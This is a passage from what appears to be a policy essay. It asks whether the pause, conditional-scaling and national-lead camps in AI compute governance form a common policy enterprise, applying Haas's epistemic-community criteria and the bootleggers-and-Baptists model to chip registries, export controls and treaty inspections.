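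Some supporters of the chip bills, such as the shipment-tracking companies, fit the bootleggers' role in Yandle's model. National-lead advocates fit that role poorly, because they state their aim openly and believe it benefits others too. But the model is still a useful warning for groups that join such an alliance on moral grounds. A Sunday ban moved alcohol sales to other sellers without necessarily reducing drinking, and the Baptists could mistake the law for a success. Safety groups that endorse the chip bills could make a similar mistake, since those bills leave American developers as free as before.

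The best description depends on how the camps behave and what they believe. The four tests below cover what the camps want from a tool, why they expect it to work, and what they would do after success or in a dispute.

### Do the camps specify the same instrument?

Pause, conditional-scaling and national-lead advocates share a common policy enterprise where the instrument they share measures something, as a FLOP count, a chip registry or an audit does. An optimist could say that their remaining disagreements are about what limits to set using those measurements.

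One objection is that changing the settings of a policy instrument often changes the instrument itself. A low ceiling on compute needs constant monitoring that a high threshold for testing does not, and the camps would put different people in control of a licensing system.

On the loose reading, the three camps share a policy enterprise in counting chips, adding up FLOP and inspecting data centres, because they apply the same practices to the same objects, but not in ceilings and licences, where their practices differ. On the strict reading, they share no policy enterprise at all, because they collect the same figures to decide different things.

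### Do they share causal beliefs about compute?

All three camps accept the basic case for governing compute, which is that compute makes models more capable and is easier to control than algorithms. They also draw on the same research. MIRI's draft treaty relies on published estimates of algorithmic progress that a defender of test triggers would also accept, and researchers working on a halt use the same inventory of the world's chips as people who study smuggling.

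There is also some evidence that the beliefs affect which policy tools each constituency chooses. If someone published a method of training a frontier model on 200 chips, national-lead advocates would have much less reason to ration hardware, conditional-scaling advocates would look for another trigger for their tests, and pause advocates would put more weight on restricting research. All three would change their tools in response to evidence, as Haas expected of epistemic communities but not of interest groups.

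But the shared causal beliefs Haas describes must also connect policies to results, and the camps disagree about that connection. Conditional-scaling advocates trust tests to show whether a model is safe enough to release, while MIRI does not trust them for superintelligence. The two sides disagree about what counts as evidence as well as about causes, so the dispute also affects shared notions of validity. Dunlop reads Haas as treating shared causal beliefs and shared notions of validity as the two essential criteria for an epistemic community.

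National-lead advocates share an aim but disagree about cause and effect, as the dispute over H200 sales showed. In Haas's table, a group with shared values and disputed causal beliefs is an interest group or a social movement.

Pause, conditional-scaling and national-lead advocates all believe that chips matter, as they must for counting chips to make sense. If a common policy enterprise requires only that shared belief, they have one, but if it also requires agreement on what the counting will bring about, they don't, because they disagree about that.

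### Would each camp keep its support once it had what it wanted?

The camps would reach their goals at very different times. A national-lead advocate might get the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028. The tools would still be useful after that, since a lead can shrink, but the case for them would depend on what China was doing. If Huawei supplied most of what Chinese developers needed, tracking American chips would do much less to protect that lead, and exporters would have a strong argument for ending the tracking.

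Pause advocates would need the inventory more after a treaty than before it, because a halt would depend on inspections. Their support would end much later, if ever, once researchers had shown that they could build superintelligence safely. Conditional-scaling advocates have no such end point, because each new generation of models needs testing, but they would drop the compute threshold if they found a better way to choose which models to test.

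Losing interest after success would not show that the camps lacked a common enterprise. Cross describes a group of experts who persuaded governments to include services in trade negotiations in the 1980s, and whose influence declined once governments were convinced. Few people would say that those experts lacked a common enterprise. But unlike those experts, who succeeded together, the compute camps could succeed only separately.

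Different timetables can also help, as they did with the missile treaty. A law on chip smuggling could give national-lead advocates their result within a year or two and leave a record that treaty negotiators could use in the 2030s. But those who benefit first may stop funding the system before others, including pause advocates, need it.

According to the concluding article to Haas's volume, the influence of epistemic communities persists mainly through the institutions they help create. A registry with its own staff, budget and legal duties could outlast the coalition that set it up, as many government offices do. A programme that rests on one president's order may not, as happened with the Commerce Department's short-lived rule on reporting large training runs.

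On the loose reading, the answer is yes as long as the practice continues, whatever people's reasons for keeping to it. On the strict reading, the answer is no, because two of the three camps can each imagine a different success after which they would give up compute governance.

### Does support survive a conflict of ends?

So far the camps have mostly avoided the conflict, because neither the chip bills nor the open letter forced anyone to choose between goals. Supporters can also point to Amodei, who has not yet had to give up either export controls or talks with China.

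In Dunlop's summary, James Sebenius, who contributed to Haas's volume, argues that experts start with a natural coalition of people who believe them and have to bargain with others to form a winning one. On this view, conflicts of ends are normal, and coalitions survive them by trading. A pause advocate might accept export controls that exempt members of a future treaty. A national-lead advocate might accept inspections of American data centres if Chinese ones opened on the same day. The Senate approved the missile treaty by a huge margin although its supporters disagreed about what it was for.

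The conflicts so far are less encouraging. Selling chips to China in return for inspections would appeal more to pause advocates than to most sponsors of the chip bills, and Amodei would put export controls first. A coalition has nobody to rank its aims in this way. The proposed moratorium on data centres divided politicians who all wanted to restrict chip exports.

On the strict reading, the camps do not form a common policy enterprise, because they lack a shared purpose that could settle these disputes. On the loose reading, they do for practices that leave the disputed decision to someone else. Two governments that disagree about whether a training run should go ahead can still use the same method to measure it, but they cannot share an operating licence in the same way, because a licence determines whether the chips may run.
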